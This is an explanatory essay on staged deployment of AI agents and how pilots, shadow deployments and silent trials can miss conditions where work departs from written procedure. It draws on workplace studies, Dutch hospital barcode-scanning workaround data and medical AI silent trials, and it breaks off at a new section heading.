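# Do pilots and shadow deployments of AI agents test the conditions where work departs from procedure?

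## Written procedure, actual work and the stages of a trial

An AI agent is a software system that carries out work in several steps by itself. It reads a case, decides what to do and then acts, for example by paying out money, changing a record or steering a vehicle. Organisations usually test an agent on past cases, run it silently beside the existing process, let it handle some live cases in a small pilot, and widen its use when it meets criteria they have set. This is called staged deployment, and each step gives the system more cases or more authority.

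Researchers who watch people at work have reported for more than forty years that practice departs from written procedure, and that these departures are strongly related to workload, unusual cases and missing or broken equipment. A pilot or shadow deployment that runs through a few quiet weeks may therefore test an agent mostly on the part of the job that the procedure describes well.

### A refund while the system is down

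Suppose a clerk handles refunds at an online shop. The written procedure is to look up the parcel in the warehouse system, confirm that the return has arrived, and then pay the refund. One day the warehouse system is down. A long-standing customer who wants €30 back sends a photo of the post-office receipt, and the clerk pays. When the system comes back that evening, the clerk looks up the parcel, sees that it has arrived, ticks "return confirmed" and closes the case.

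Work-as-imagined is work as procedures, managers and designers describe it, in this case the three steps. Work-as-done is work as people carry it out under the conditions they face, in this case paying based on a photo. The outage produced an exception, a case that the written procedure does not cover or covers wrongly. If clerks at this shop generally pay small sums based on a photo when the system is down, they have a workaround, an informal practice for handling an exception.

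Performance variability is a wider term that covers all the ordinary adjustments people make to fit their work to changing conditions, such as skimming long messages on a busy afternoon or double-checking an address that looks odd. These adjustments produce both success and failure. If the customer had forged the receipt, the same decision would have cost the shop €30, and an auditor would have recorded it as a breach of the rule.

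An agent in the clerk's place could hold the refund until the system returned, pay on the photo, or escalate, which means handing the case or a question about it to a human. The three steps don't specify which of these is right. The clerk knew the customer, the size of the risk and probably what the supervisor would tolerate.

### What people do with procedures

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made audio recordings of a real case of this sort in the summer of 1979. Designers of office software at the time treated clerical work as carrying out prescribed steps. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) follows a clerk and a supervisor in the accounting office of a large corporation, where the rule was to pay a bill only after matching the purchase order, the receiving department's list of what had arrived, and the supplier's invoice.

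An overdue invoice came in for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The original purchase order was missing. The receiving list showed that all eight items had been delivered, but the file of paid bills held invoices only for items 3 and 8. The supplier said that only 6 and 7 were still unpaid. The two searched the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page, and that the tax on it was too high for that item alone. The missing first page must have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5. They decided to pay for 6 and 7 and to get a copy of the lost page from the supplier. In Suchman's account, the office paid as though the record were complete and filled in the papers afterwards.

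She insists that this is not fakery. Accounting records have to be orderly, and the clerks' job is to produce that order from messy cases. But this means that someone who later judges software against such files can see what the search found and very little of how it was done.

Suchman's longer study, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), generalised the point. She argued that plans are necessarily vague because they must leave room for unforeseeable circumstances, and that accounts given afterwards leave out the improvising and describe the action as if it had followed the plan. Her evidence was a close analysis of people trying to use a large photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that users act out plans. The system was insensitive to users' particular circumstances, which made it possible to build but was also its basic limitation.

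Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired the same company's copiers. *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 1996) describes their work as continuous, highly skilled improvisation among technician, customer and machine. According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), however, the corporation held that a technician needed only to read and to use hand tools, since the service documentation would direct everything else. Technicians faced with a difficult fault told each other "war stories" about earlier repairs to find a diagnosis that fitted. The corporation discouraged this talk. It measured the work by calls taken, calls closed, time taken and parts used, so its figures did not include the conversations that solved the hard cases.

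Both researchers worked inside one company, and Suchman called her accounting study suggestive rather than exhaustive. Neither counted how often people depart from procedure, but their studies show how capable people can do so routinely while the records look regular.

### Pressure, adjustment and capacity

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, found the same gap by studying industrial accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) stated that people practically never follow rules and instructions to the letter. Instructions are usually written with one task in mind, but workers have several under way at once and too little time. Civil servants can go on strike just by following the rules. Even in nuclear power stations, where work is tightly constrained, researchers kept finding that operators modified their instructions, and Rasmussen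 judged these violations quite rational given the workload and timing.

Rasmussen also explained why such departures tend in one direction. He described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the firm, crossing the second makes the workload unacceptable, and crossing the third makes the work functionally unacceptable, so that accidents can happen. Workers constantly try small variations and learn which ones save effort, while managers push for lower cost. These pressures move work away from the first two boundaries, so practice very likely drifts towards the third, which he calls the boundary of acceptable performance.

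The drift is hard to see because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. When someone breaches one layer, nothing visible happens, and the remaining margin depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's main evidence is accident reports, including those on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. For the ferry, he traced decisions about equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, schedule and docking, each a local attempt to keep costs down. The reports make his account plausible, but they cover only cases in which the boundary was crossed, so they cannot show how many organisations drifted just as far and stopped.

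The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel drew attention to work that goes right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the failure, and almost nobody studies the 9,999 successes. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) distinguishes two ways of thinking about safety. Safety-I means that as few things as possible go wrong. It assumes that success comes from following the procedure and failure from some malfunction, so the remedy is to find the faulty part and enforce the procedure more strictly. Safety-II means that as many things as possible go right, and it assumes they do so because people adjust their work to the conditions.

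On this view, success and failure have the same source. People have limited time, materials and information, so their adjustments are always approximate, according to Hollnagel's (2017) lecture slides. An approximation that is good enough on most days will occasionally be wrong. The same slides class design, planning, safety management and auditing as work-as-imagined. This is awkward for evaluators of AI agents, who usually work from designs, plans and audit records. But practice can also be wrong. Someone has to examine the clerk's workaround to find out whether it is a sensible response to an outage or a continuing opportunity for fraud.

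David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, provides the most useful concepts for describing what happens as load rises. Every system has a finite capacity to respond, and saturation is the point at which demand uses it up. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses quickly when events push it past its limits. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, the ability to extend capacity at those limits by finding new resources, changing priorities or working differently. His standard example is the emergency department, where staff reorganise as patient numbers climb and, in the extreme case, after a mass-casualty event.

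Woods also claims that the systems people design and run are generally more brittle than those in charge believe, because staff anticipate bottlenecks and fill gaps, and their success hides the need for this work. If that is right, an organisation could replace some of those staff with an agent and lose a capacity it never knew it had. The loss would not show until demand next approached the limit of what the system could handle, so a trial could miss it.

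### Where the theory is hard to test

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, M. D. Cooper (2020), of the company BSMS Inc., makes the bluntest case against this literature. He calls the main tenets of Safety-II and its relatives untested propositions. In his reading, no peer-reviewed study had shown that any of them improves safety or reduces injuries. He also complains that Hollnagel keeps changing the definitions and that the school has no practical methods of its own. Cooper describes the article as a position paper meant to start a debate, but some of its objections are hard to answer.

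If performance variability attributes both good and bad outcomes to the same adjustments, no outcome counts against the theory, and it predicts little unless someone specifies beforehand which adjustments will fail under which conditions. Rasmussen's boundary has a similar problem, because people often learn where it was only after an accident. Woods does offer a measurable quantity, the capacity still free relative to future demand, but he cites mostly case studies as evidence.

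Cooper's criticism applies mainly to the claim that organisations become safer by adopting the new view. Whether an agent's trial meets the conditions of real work depends on three narrower claims: people depart from procedure, they do so more under some conditions than others, and records often miss these departures. Observers can check all three, and researchers on hospital wards have since counted workarounds directly. The older fieldwork supports the first and third claims well. For the second, it offers good reasons and telling cases to suggest that departures cluster under load and during breakdowns, but no rates.

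### From offline test to full release

An agent usually reaches full use in five stages, though organisations merge, skip or reorder some of them. The stages are described below using the refund agent as the example.

| Stage | What the agent sees | What it can affect | Who is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Past or made-up refund requests | Nothing | Developers, who score its answers |
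| Shadow deployment | Live requests as they arrive | Nothing; it only logs what it would have done | Developers, sometimes with a few clerks who review the log |
| Pilot | Live requests from chosen sites, users or case types, for a set time | Those requests, often after a clerk approves each action | The project team and the clerks involved |
| Canary release | A small share of all live requests, perhaps 1 to 5 percent | Those requests | Automatic monitors and engineers on call |
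| Full release | All live requests within its remit | All of them | Monitors, ordinary supervisors and customers who complain |

For an offline test, developers need an answer key, which they normally take from what clerks did in the past. The agent gets only the request and the saved data fields, so it lacks any information the clerks got by phoning the warehouse or talking to a colleague.

Shadow deployment, which medical researchers call a silent trial, runs the system on live inputs while its outputs have no effect. This is the easiest way to expose an agent to real working conditions, including outages. Comparing outputs with what actually happened is fairly direct for a system that gives a single answer, such as a patient's risk score, but less so for an agent that works in several steps. If the refund agent would have asked the customer for a second photo, the customer never receives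 the request, so the rest of that exchange doesn't happen. The log is therefore good evidence about the agent's first step but poor evidence about later ones, unless engineers simulate the customer.

A pilot is real use limited to a few sites, users or case types for a set time. At this stage, customers respond to the agent, and its mistakes have consequences. The team chooses where to run the pilot, often picking a site with willing staff, working equipment and simple cases. This is reasonable for avoiding harm, but less so for finding out how the agent performs in difficult conditions. Clerks who know that a pilot is running may also pay closer attention and catch errors that they would let pass a year later.

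In a canary release, engineers send a small share of ordinary traffic to the new system and the rest to the old process. If the share is random, it contains the same mix of hard and easy cases as the whole, which is seldom true of a pilot. Monitors compare error rates, payments and complaints between the two streams. If the gap passes a limit, they switch the traffic back to the old process, which is still running.

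That fallback tends to shrink at full release. The clerks move to other work, and after a while nobody on the floor remembers what people did when the warehouse system was down.

### Exit criteria

An exit criterion is the condition a system must meet to move from one stage of deployment to the next. A complete criterion specifies a measure, a threshold, and the cases or period over which it applies. For the refund agent, the criterion might be that its decisions match the clerk's in at least 95 percent of 2,000 requests over four weeks.

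*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as a group of Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes sees it. In its framework, which draws on interviews, surveys and workshops with such organisations, delivery moves from a proof of concept to a minimal working product and then to rollout, and each step requires meeting a threshold fixed in advance. The paper describes these thresholds as provisional. A team can confirm an application's value only once people use it in real operations, so the framework gives the most weight to evidence from late stages and from after deployment. This weighting seems right, but it means that each decision to go ahead rests on the weaker evidence from the stage before.

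The example criterion counts requests regardless of the conditions in which they arrived. To account for those conditions, the team would have to divide the requests into strata, which are subsets of cases defined by a condition such as night shift, peak load or a rare case type. An agent can meet a 95 percent average while doing badly in a small stratum. The team would also have to count episodes separately. An episode is one occurrence of an abnormal condition, however many cases it affects. An outage that affects 300 refunds supplies 300 cases, but they all share one cause, one group of staff on duty and one time of year, and the next outage may be quite different.

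### Three ways to miss a condition

A trial can meet every criterion and still miss a condition that matters. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

An unsampled condition is one that did not occur during the trial, or that someone excluded from it. For example, the warehouse system stays up throughout the shop's four-week trial in February, or it goes down one Monday and an analyst removes that day from the data because the inputs were incomplete. Rasmussen warned in 1997 that when an industry has to demonstrate very low accident probabilities, its models must include very rare conditions as well as normal or average performance. Staging the condition deliberately helps, and so does a longer trial, though only slowly when the condition is rare.

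An unrecorded departure is a departure from procedure during the trial that doesn't appear in the data used to judge the system. Suppose a clerk pays a refund on the basis of a photo, before the warehouse system confirms the return, and the closed case reads "return confirmed". A shadow agent given the same request proposes to wait for the warehouse system. An evaluator comparing the two would mark the agent wrong, because the record doesn't show that the clerk broke the rule. More weeks of the same data would only add more such cases. To find these departures, somebody has to watch the work or ask the clerks, who need to feel safe answering.

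A scale effect is a condition that arises only when the system acts for real or at high volume. Say the shop receives 200 requests an hour, the agent escalates one in ten, and the supervisor can handle 12 escalations an hour. In a canary release with 5 percent of the traffic, the supervisor gets one escalation an hour. At full release 20 arrive, the queue grows by eight every hour, and the supervisor reaches saturation even though the agent behaves as before. Other scale effects come from people's reactions, for instance when customers discover that a photo of a receipt is enough to get paid. Rasmussen's group often found that people adapted to a local safety improvement in unpredicted ways that cancelled it out. Rasmussen also thought that tighter coupling between systems was making small local experiments less reliable.

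A real event can fall under more than one of these. A regional power cut may not occur during the trial period, and it may also cause trouble mainly because thousands of agents request human help within the same ten minutes. Even if a power cut did occur during the trial, that queue of requests would not form with only a handful of agents running.

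## Barcode medication scanning in four Dutch hospitals

The fieldwork on accounts clerks and copier technicians showed that capable people depart from procedure, but not how often. Hospital medication rounds are a good place to measure this because the procedure is written down, nurses repeat it many times a day, and an observer walking beside the cart can see most of the steps. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) used such observations in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* to estimate how workarounds vary with staffing, time of day and type of drug.

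### The prescribed steps

Hospitals introduced barcode scanning to help nurses give the right drug to the right patient, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, set out the procedure in seven steps. The nurse:

1. scans their own badge to open the system;
2. collects the drugs from the supply area;
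3. checks the labels against the patient's electronic medication record;
4. scans the barcode on each drug packet;
5. scans the barcode on the patient's wristband;
6. gives the drugs;
7. documents having given them.

If a drug doesn't match the patient or the order, the computer beeps or shows a warning. The nurse can correct the mistake or override the warning and enter a reason, which the system stores.

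Scanning prevents errors only if the nurse does it for one patient at a time and before the patient takes the drug, since a later scan can only document a mistake. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* (2022), add that someone must also check that the wristband belongs to the person wearing it.

The four Dutch hospitals each had their own software and rules for awkward cases, which are listed in the study's protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017). If a patient was asleep, nurses in one hospital had to leave the drugs at the bedside, register them as given, and check at 2 a.m. Nurses in two others had to hold the drugs back and write a note. The fourth hospital had no instruction. The same act could therefore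 be correct in one hospital and a workaround in another. A nurse who followed the first hospital's rule would register a dose as given before the patient had taken it.

### What the observers counted

From 2014 to 2016, three trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on medication rounds in internal medicine and surgical wards. They used disguised observation, telling the nurses that they were there to monitor how the drug distribution system performed. After each round, the students compared their notes with the ward's written procedures and counted any departure as a workaround.

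Van der Veen and colleagues recorded 5,793 administrations by 272 nurses to 1,230 patients, and saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of them (62.7 percent). That was almost eight times the 8 percent they had assumed when planning the size of the study. They had run a small pilot in four other hospitals that used scanning only in part, and found medication error rates of 2, 4, 5 and 20 percent. Those average just under 8, which is probably where the assumption came from. It was only a planning figure, but it came from specialists who had already been on the wards.

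In 36 percent of the administrations with a workaround, the workaround was procedural, such as not scanning anything. In 28 percent it involved the patient's barcode, typically because the patient wore no wristband. In 11 percent it involved the drug's barcode or the alerts, with nurses scanning drugs for several patients at once, scanning them long before giving them, or ignoring a warning. The paper does not break down the remaining quarter.

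The table gives the published counts for some of the conditions the researchers compared, with the rates that follow from them.

| Condition | Administrations | With a workaround | Rate | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer patients per nurse | 3,167 | 1,412 | 44.6% | reference |
| Six or more patients per nurse | 2,626 | 2,221 | 84.6% | 5.61 (2.90–10.83) |
| Round at 6–10 a.m. | 3,284 | 1,775 | 54.0% | reference |
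| Round at 10 a.m.–2 p.m. | 258 | 160 | 62.0% | 1.57 (0.93–2.66) |
| Round at 2–6 p.m. | 944 | 472 | 50.0% | 1.60 (1.05–2.45) |
| Round at 6–10 p.m. | 1,307 | 1,226 | 93.8% | 3.60 (2.11–6.14) |
| Digestive and metabolic drugs | 1,313 | 757 | 57.7% | reference |
| Rarely used drug classes | 217 | 144 | 66.4% | 1.49 (1.05–2.11) |
| Nurse with under two years' experience | 896 | 541 | 60.4% | reference |
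| Nurse with two years or more | 4,849 | 3,069 | 63.3% | 1.03 (0.60–1.76) |

Odds are the number of administrations with a workaround divided by the number without. At five or fewer patients per nurse, the odds were 1,412 to 1,755, or about 0.8. At six or more, they were 2,221 to 405, or about 5.5, which is 6.8 times as high. The adjusted ratio of 5.61 comes from a regression model that also accounts for ward type, day, time of the round, drug, several other factors, and differences in workaround rates between wards and between nurses. The rate of workarounds a little less than doubled, so the ratio does not mean that they were 5.61 times as common.

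Irregular cases had a smaller effect than load. Besides the rarely used drug classes, drugs that patients don't swallow had somewhat higher odds of a workaround (1.28). Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that nurses may forget to scan inhalers and creams because patients often use their own, and that the bag in which a nurse has mixed powder for an infusion has no barcode, even if the vial of powder had one.

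The rarely used classes made up 3.7 percent of administrations. An agent that handled all 217 of those cases wrongly and all the others correctly would score 96.3 percent and pass the 95 percent criterion in the refund example.

Experience made no significant difference. The researchers only compared nurses with more and less than two years' experience, so they could have missed a more gradual effect. Still, the result does not support the idea that workarounds are mainly beginners' mistakes.

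### What a pilot on well-staffed wards would have reported

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to follow the scans during a medication round, identify late or missing doses, and prompt the nurse or order replacements from the pharmacy. The agent relies on nurses scanning as the procedure prescribes. The project team pilots it on wards with at most five patients per nurse, because staff there have time to take part.

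If those wards resembled the better-staffed ones in the Dutch study, the team would find workarounds in 44.6 percent of administrations. The study's overall rate was 18 points higher, and the rate where nurses had six or more patients each was 84.6 percent. The pilot would leave out 45 percent of all administrations and 61 percent of those with a workaround.

The overall rate is the average of the rates in the two strata, weighted by their shares of the administrations:

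0.547 × 44.6% + 0.453 × 84.6% = 62.7%

The team can get the 44.6 percent from the pilot and the two shares from the staff rota, but it has no source for the 84.6 percent. Without it, the overall rate could be anywhere from 24.4 percent, if nurses on the busy wards never used a workaround, to 69.7 percent, if they always did. Running the pilot longer on the same wards would not narrow this range. It would make the 44.6 percent more precise, but that figure would still be 18 points too low for the hospital as a whole. With 3,167 administrations, the usual margin of sampling error is already under two points, or somewhat more after accounting for repeated observations of the same nurses.

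The 62.7 percent also depends on what share of the observed administrations took place at six or more patients per nurse. The observers picked rounds at random, with a minimum number for each day, and did not try to match the hospitals' total workload. For a hospital where that share was 70 percent, the same two rates would give 72.6 percent.

A pilot limited to the morning round, when the project team is likely to be in the building, would have measured a rate of 54.0 percent and missed the evening rate of 93.8 percent. Many teams would probably start with mornings on well-staffed wards, but the published tables don't combine staffing with time of day, so the rate for that combination is unknown. The tables also have no figures for 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

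### How much of the difference comes from load

The study is observational, and its largest effect is the one most open to other explanations. The mean number of patients per nurse was 5, 4, 7 and 6 in the four hospitals, so two hospitals fall on each side of the cut-off. Comparing light and heavy loads therefore partly compares hospitals, which also differed in software and written rules. The regression model includes ward and nurse but has no term for hospital. Some of the 5.61 may reflect scanners that were harder to use or stricter rules in the two hospitals with fewer nurses per patient.

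Other results don't all fit a simple account in which more work means more workarounds:

- The number of drugs per patient is also a measure of workload, and it had no significant association with workarounds. The raw rate was actually highest for patients who received a single drug.
- The afternoon rate, at 50.0 percent, was below the morning rate, although the adjusted odds were higher. The odds ratio was already 1.57 in the model that included only the time of the round and allowed for differences between wards and nurses. Probably the wards and nurses with low rates supplied a large share of the afternoon observations.
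- The adjusted odds were significantly higher on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays, but not on the other three days. Van der Veen and colleagues attribute this to busy weekdays, which does not explain Saturday. The published counts by day also add up to 110 fewer administrations than the total.

The evening result is more convincing because it holds after adjusting for the number of patients per nurse. It could still be due to something other than hurry, such as fewer pharmacists in the building or more patients asleep.

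The observers' presence probably lowered the rates. Koppel and colleagues, who also watched nurses openly, expected people to follow the procedure more closely when they knew they were being watched. Observers can also miss things. These errors would distort the comparison between conditions only if they were larger in some conditions than in others. A nurse with seven patients may adjust less to being watched by a student, which could exaggerate the difference.

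These doubts are serious for predicting what happens on a particular ward when two nurses call in sick, and the study gives only moderate evidence that the rate would rise as steeply as the table suggests. They matter much less for judging the pilot, because a team that tested its agent only in the two better-staffed hospitals would have got too low a figure whether staffing, software or local rules caused the difference.

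The nurses in the study used scanners without AI agents. An agent wouldn't rush when a ward is short of staff, so it wouldn't reproduce the departures from procedure that people make to save time. But it would still encounter missing wristbands and infusion bags without barcodes, and it would depend on nurses who do rush. The input to the agent in the example would therefore get worse as workload rose, which is when a reminder about a missed dose might be most useful.

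### Workarounds and medication errors

The observers also recorded medication errors. A companion study of the same 5,793 administrations, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% interval 2.49–3.78). Omissions, in which the patient did not get a prescribed drug, made up 78 percent of the errors. Another 8 percent were drugs that nobody had ordered, and 6 percent were wrong doses.

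The abstract of that study gives a workaround rate of 66 percent but doesn't show how it was calculated. The later paper reports workarounds in 3,633 of the same 5,793 administrations, which is 62.7 percent. The higher figure may be an error or may come from an earlier count, so 62.7 percent is safer to use because it follows from the published counts.

Workarounds surely caused some of the errors, since a nurse who doesn't scan gets no warning about a wrong drug. But most of the errors were omissions, and workarounds may not have caused all of these, because a busy evening can lead a nurse both to skip a scan and to forget a tablet. The definitions may also overlap. One of the protocol's examples of a workaround is a nurse who is interrupted and forgets a patient, and the drugs that patient missed would presumably count as omissions too. Any overlap would strengthen the association by definition.

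Still, the check that nurses were bypassing catches mistakes. In one year at four American hospitals, Koppel and colleagues counted 23,828 alerts after which the user apparently changed the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert. That is nearly four per thousand scans.

### Records that look compliant

Koppel and colleagues studied scanning at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings, joined one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of computer logs. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. The causes included flat batteries, lost wireless connections, chewed or soaked wristbands, barcodes covered by labels reminding nurses to scan them, carts too big for the patient's room, emergencies, and too few staff.

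As a workaround, nurses printed extra copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on desks, doorframes, supply cupboards, clipboards and the scanners themselves, or wore several on their sleeves. The computer accepts these copies, so the log shows correct scans of the patient and the drug, in the right order, even though the nurse may have been standing in the corridor. The log does not record the workaround, so a team that compared a shadow agent with it would assume that the nurse had identified the patient at the bedside.

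The logs contain some departures from procedure, because the system prompts nurses for a reason whenever they override it. In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals in the study overrode the system for 10.3 percent of medication administrations. That is far below the 62.7 percent in the Netherlands, but the hospitals, systems and definitions differ. Koppel and colleagues also warn that overrides do not measure how often workarounds occur.

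For about three quarters of the medication overrides, nurses entered only that the barcode would not scan, without specifying whether the fault lay in the barcode, the scanner or something else. They logged equipment problems, such as dead batteries and computer downtime, as the reason for 1,334 patient overrides and 575 medication overrides that month. In interviews, nurses also cited staff shortages as a reason for not scanning, but shortages do not appear among the logged reasons. An evaluator who used only the log could learn something about broken equipment but almost nothing about workload, which had the strongest association with workarounds in the Dutch study.

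The equipment in that study is now about twenty years old, and some of its faults have probably disappeared. But *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, found that interruptions, missing barcodes and a poor fit with clinical workflow still undermine the benefits of scanning.

Recorded times can also be wrong. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied electronic medication records on six wards of two Australian hospitals, over 91 full or partial shifts. The system let nurses sign off a drug only from a set time. Some nurses gave the drug earlier, when they were already with the patient, and signed when the system allowed. Staff who supported the software acknowledged that the recorded times did not always match what had happened, and that they had to infer the actual workflow.

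One of the hospitals displayed a clock symbol beside the name of any patient whose drugs were overdue. Nurses there took it as a sign of personal failure, and some marked late drugs as "delayed" to make it disappear. In the other hospital, where the alert appeared only inside the patient's record and a team shared responsibility for the round, nurses mostly treated it as a reminder. An agent that tracked overdue drugs and showed the results to everyone could therefore lead nurses to change the record it was reading.

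Asking staff about their workarounds is only partly reliable. One nurse said in an interview that they never used workarounds, although the observer had seen them do so. In a group discussion with senior staff, the same nurse agreed that workarounds were a normal part of the job. Many others lowered their voices or called the practices "naughty". They believed that managers tolerated workarounds when the ward was short of staff but would not defend a nurse if something went wrong.

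### Workarounds that protect patients

The Australian nurses also gave reasons that had little to do with saving time. Their rules required them to take the computer trolley to the bedside, but when a patient had a drug-resistant infection, many left it at the door to avoid carrying bacteria to the next room. They knew this made a mix-up more likely, so they added their own checks. Some labelled the medicine cup with the patient's details, and some took a printout of the record into the room and threw it away there. Sometimes a colleague stood in the doorway and read the record aloud.

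When a prescription had expired and no doctor was available, nurses had to choose between giving the drug without a valid order and leaving the patient untreated. They also only sometimes followed the rule that two nurses must be at the bedside when certain drugs are given. One nurse told the observer that patients would miss their medicines altogether if they did this every time, but that a second nurse always came along for the more dangerous drugs.

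These are the nurses' own accounts, and they had reason to present themselves well. The fieldwork appears to be much older than the article, since the ethics approval numbers suggest a date of about 2010. There were no outcome data for the infection-control practice or the others. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found few that measured the effects of workarounds. The evidence therefore shows that some workarounds have a protective purpose, but it gives much less information about how often they succeed.

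A nurse can follow every step of the scanning procedure and still give a patient a drug meant for someone else. Lichtner and Dowding describe how this can happen when a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record. The nurse scans the patient's wristband, which opens the correct record, and then scans the drug, which matches the order, so the computer gives no warning. A nurse who knows the patient may notice that the order makes no sense and stop. Lichtner and Dowding's example is part of a conceptual analysis and they don't estimate how often this happens, but they draw on an earlier study in which a nurse described catching such orders.

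An agent trained to follow the written rule could remove this kind of safeguard. If it controlled the medication trolley and released a drug only after a bedside scan, a nurse at the door of an isolation room would have to wheel the trolley in or leave the patient waiting. Allowing scans from the corridor would help with infection control but would also make it easier to use a copied barcode. An agent that learned from what nurses usually do would have the opposite fault, because in the Dutch evening rounds nurses departed from procedure at least once in more than nine cases out of ten.

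Debono and colleagues suggest that hospitals sort their rules into three groups: rules that staff may work around when it benefits the patient, rules that they may work around with a senior colleague's guidance, and rules that they may never break. The idea comes from controls on antibiotic prescribing, and the Australian study did not test it for workarounds. Sorting the rules this way would give an agent's developers a list, which the written procedure lacks, of the steps at which the agent should refuse, ask or give way. To draw up the list, the hospital would have to get its nurses to describe the workarounds they now use quietly.

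## Silent trials and field pilots of medical AI

Before a hospital starts using an AI system, researchers can run it in a silent trial, where the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. Medicine probably has the best-documented shadow deployments, and they show fairly clearly which faults the method catches. Most of them test models that produce one score or label per patient, not AI agents.

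### A kidney model in Toronto

Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys because urine doesn't drain properly. It resolves by itself in some children, and others need surgery. Doctors usually follow these children with an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and sometimes with tests that involve radiation and a catheter. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery.

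Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. A model that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1.0, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

The developers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and set aside a fifth of them for testing. The model reached an AUC of 0.90 on that test set. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on 523 new scans from 150 children, and the AUC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity (the share of surgical cases it flagged) was 100 percent and its specificity (the share of other cases it did not flag) was zero.

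Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes of the model's poor performance. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. The balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. The images also looked different, even though the team had cropped and adjusted them in the same way. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. After the team retrained the model on both sets of scans, it reached an AUC of 0.91 on 711 more scans from 202 children.

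Almost all of the recovery was therefore due to the file format. An offline test on the old images could not have revealed this fault, and a live pilot would have revealed it by giving doctors useless predictions. The silent trial revealed it without affecting any child's care, which is a strong reason to run one.

The fault was also the easiest kind to catch, because it affected every scan. A rarer condition would have been much harder to notice. If a model with an AUC of 0.90 guessed on one scan in fifty, for instance because the clinic was using a borrowed machine that day, its AUC would fall by less than 0.02, which is well within the sampling error for a trial of this size.

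The AUC also doesn't account for the threshold at which a score leads to action. After the file-format fix, the model had a respectable AUC of 0.85, but its specificity at the chosen threshold was only 32 percent, so it would still have flagged about 263 of the 387 kidneys that did not need surgery. Retraining raised the specificity to 54 percent. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* points out that even a good threshold doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors act on the score.

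Kwong and colleagues divided their final results by sex, side of the swelling, make of ultrasound machine and postcode. Sensitivity was above 90 percent in every group where they could measure it. They state that specificity was above 50 percent in every group, but their table gives 48 percent for children with swelling on the left. None of these strata describes working conditions, such as the time of day or how full the clinic was. Because researchers, not clinic staff, ran the model, time pressure in the clinic could affect the results only through image quality.

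### What other silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched for all silent trials published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. The overwhelming majority reported AUC and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The reviewers also found relatively little about the people who would use the systems or how they would interact with them.

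No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in the statement that some trials used measures with no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

Project CANAIRI, an international consortium, is trying to write the missing guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals use silent trials too seldom and for too few purposes. They want trials to assess not just accuracy but also whether the system is practical to operate, where to set its thresholds, whether it is fair to local patients and how it fits into the workflow. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals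 adopt AI tools.

A silent trial can only partly test how well a medical AI fits the workflow. It can show whether the images arrive, whether the result is ready before the doctor needs it, and whether it would appear on the right screen, but not what a tired doctor would do with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on choosing drugs for a heart-rhythm disorder, sensibly proposes testing these in separate stages. The silent phase would check for missing data, delays and patients the model was not built for, and later studies with clinicians would examine how often they override the model or trust it too much.

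Missing data and delays are also likely to increase when a ward is busy or a computer system fails. The log of a silent trial normally records the time of every case, so a team could, with little extra work, report these figures by hour and compare them with the staff rota. This would help only if the trial ran long enough to include several days with these problems and the team kept those days in the data.

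### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

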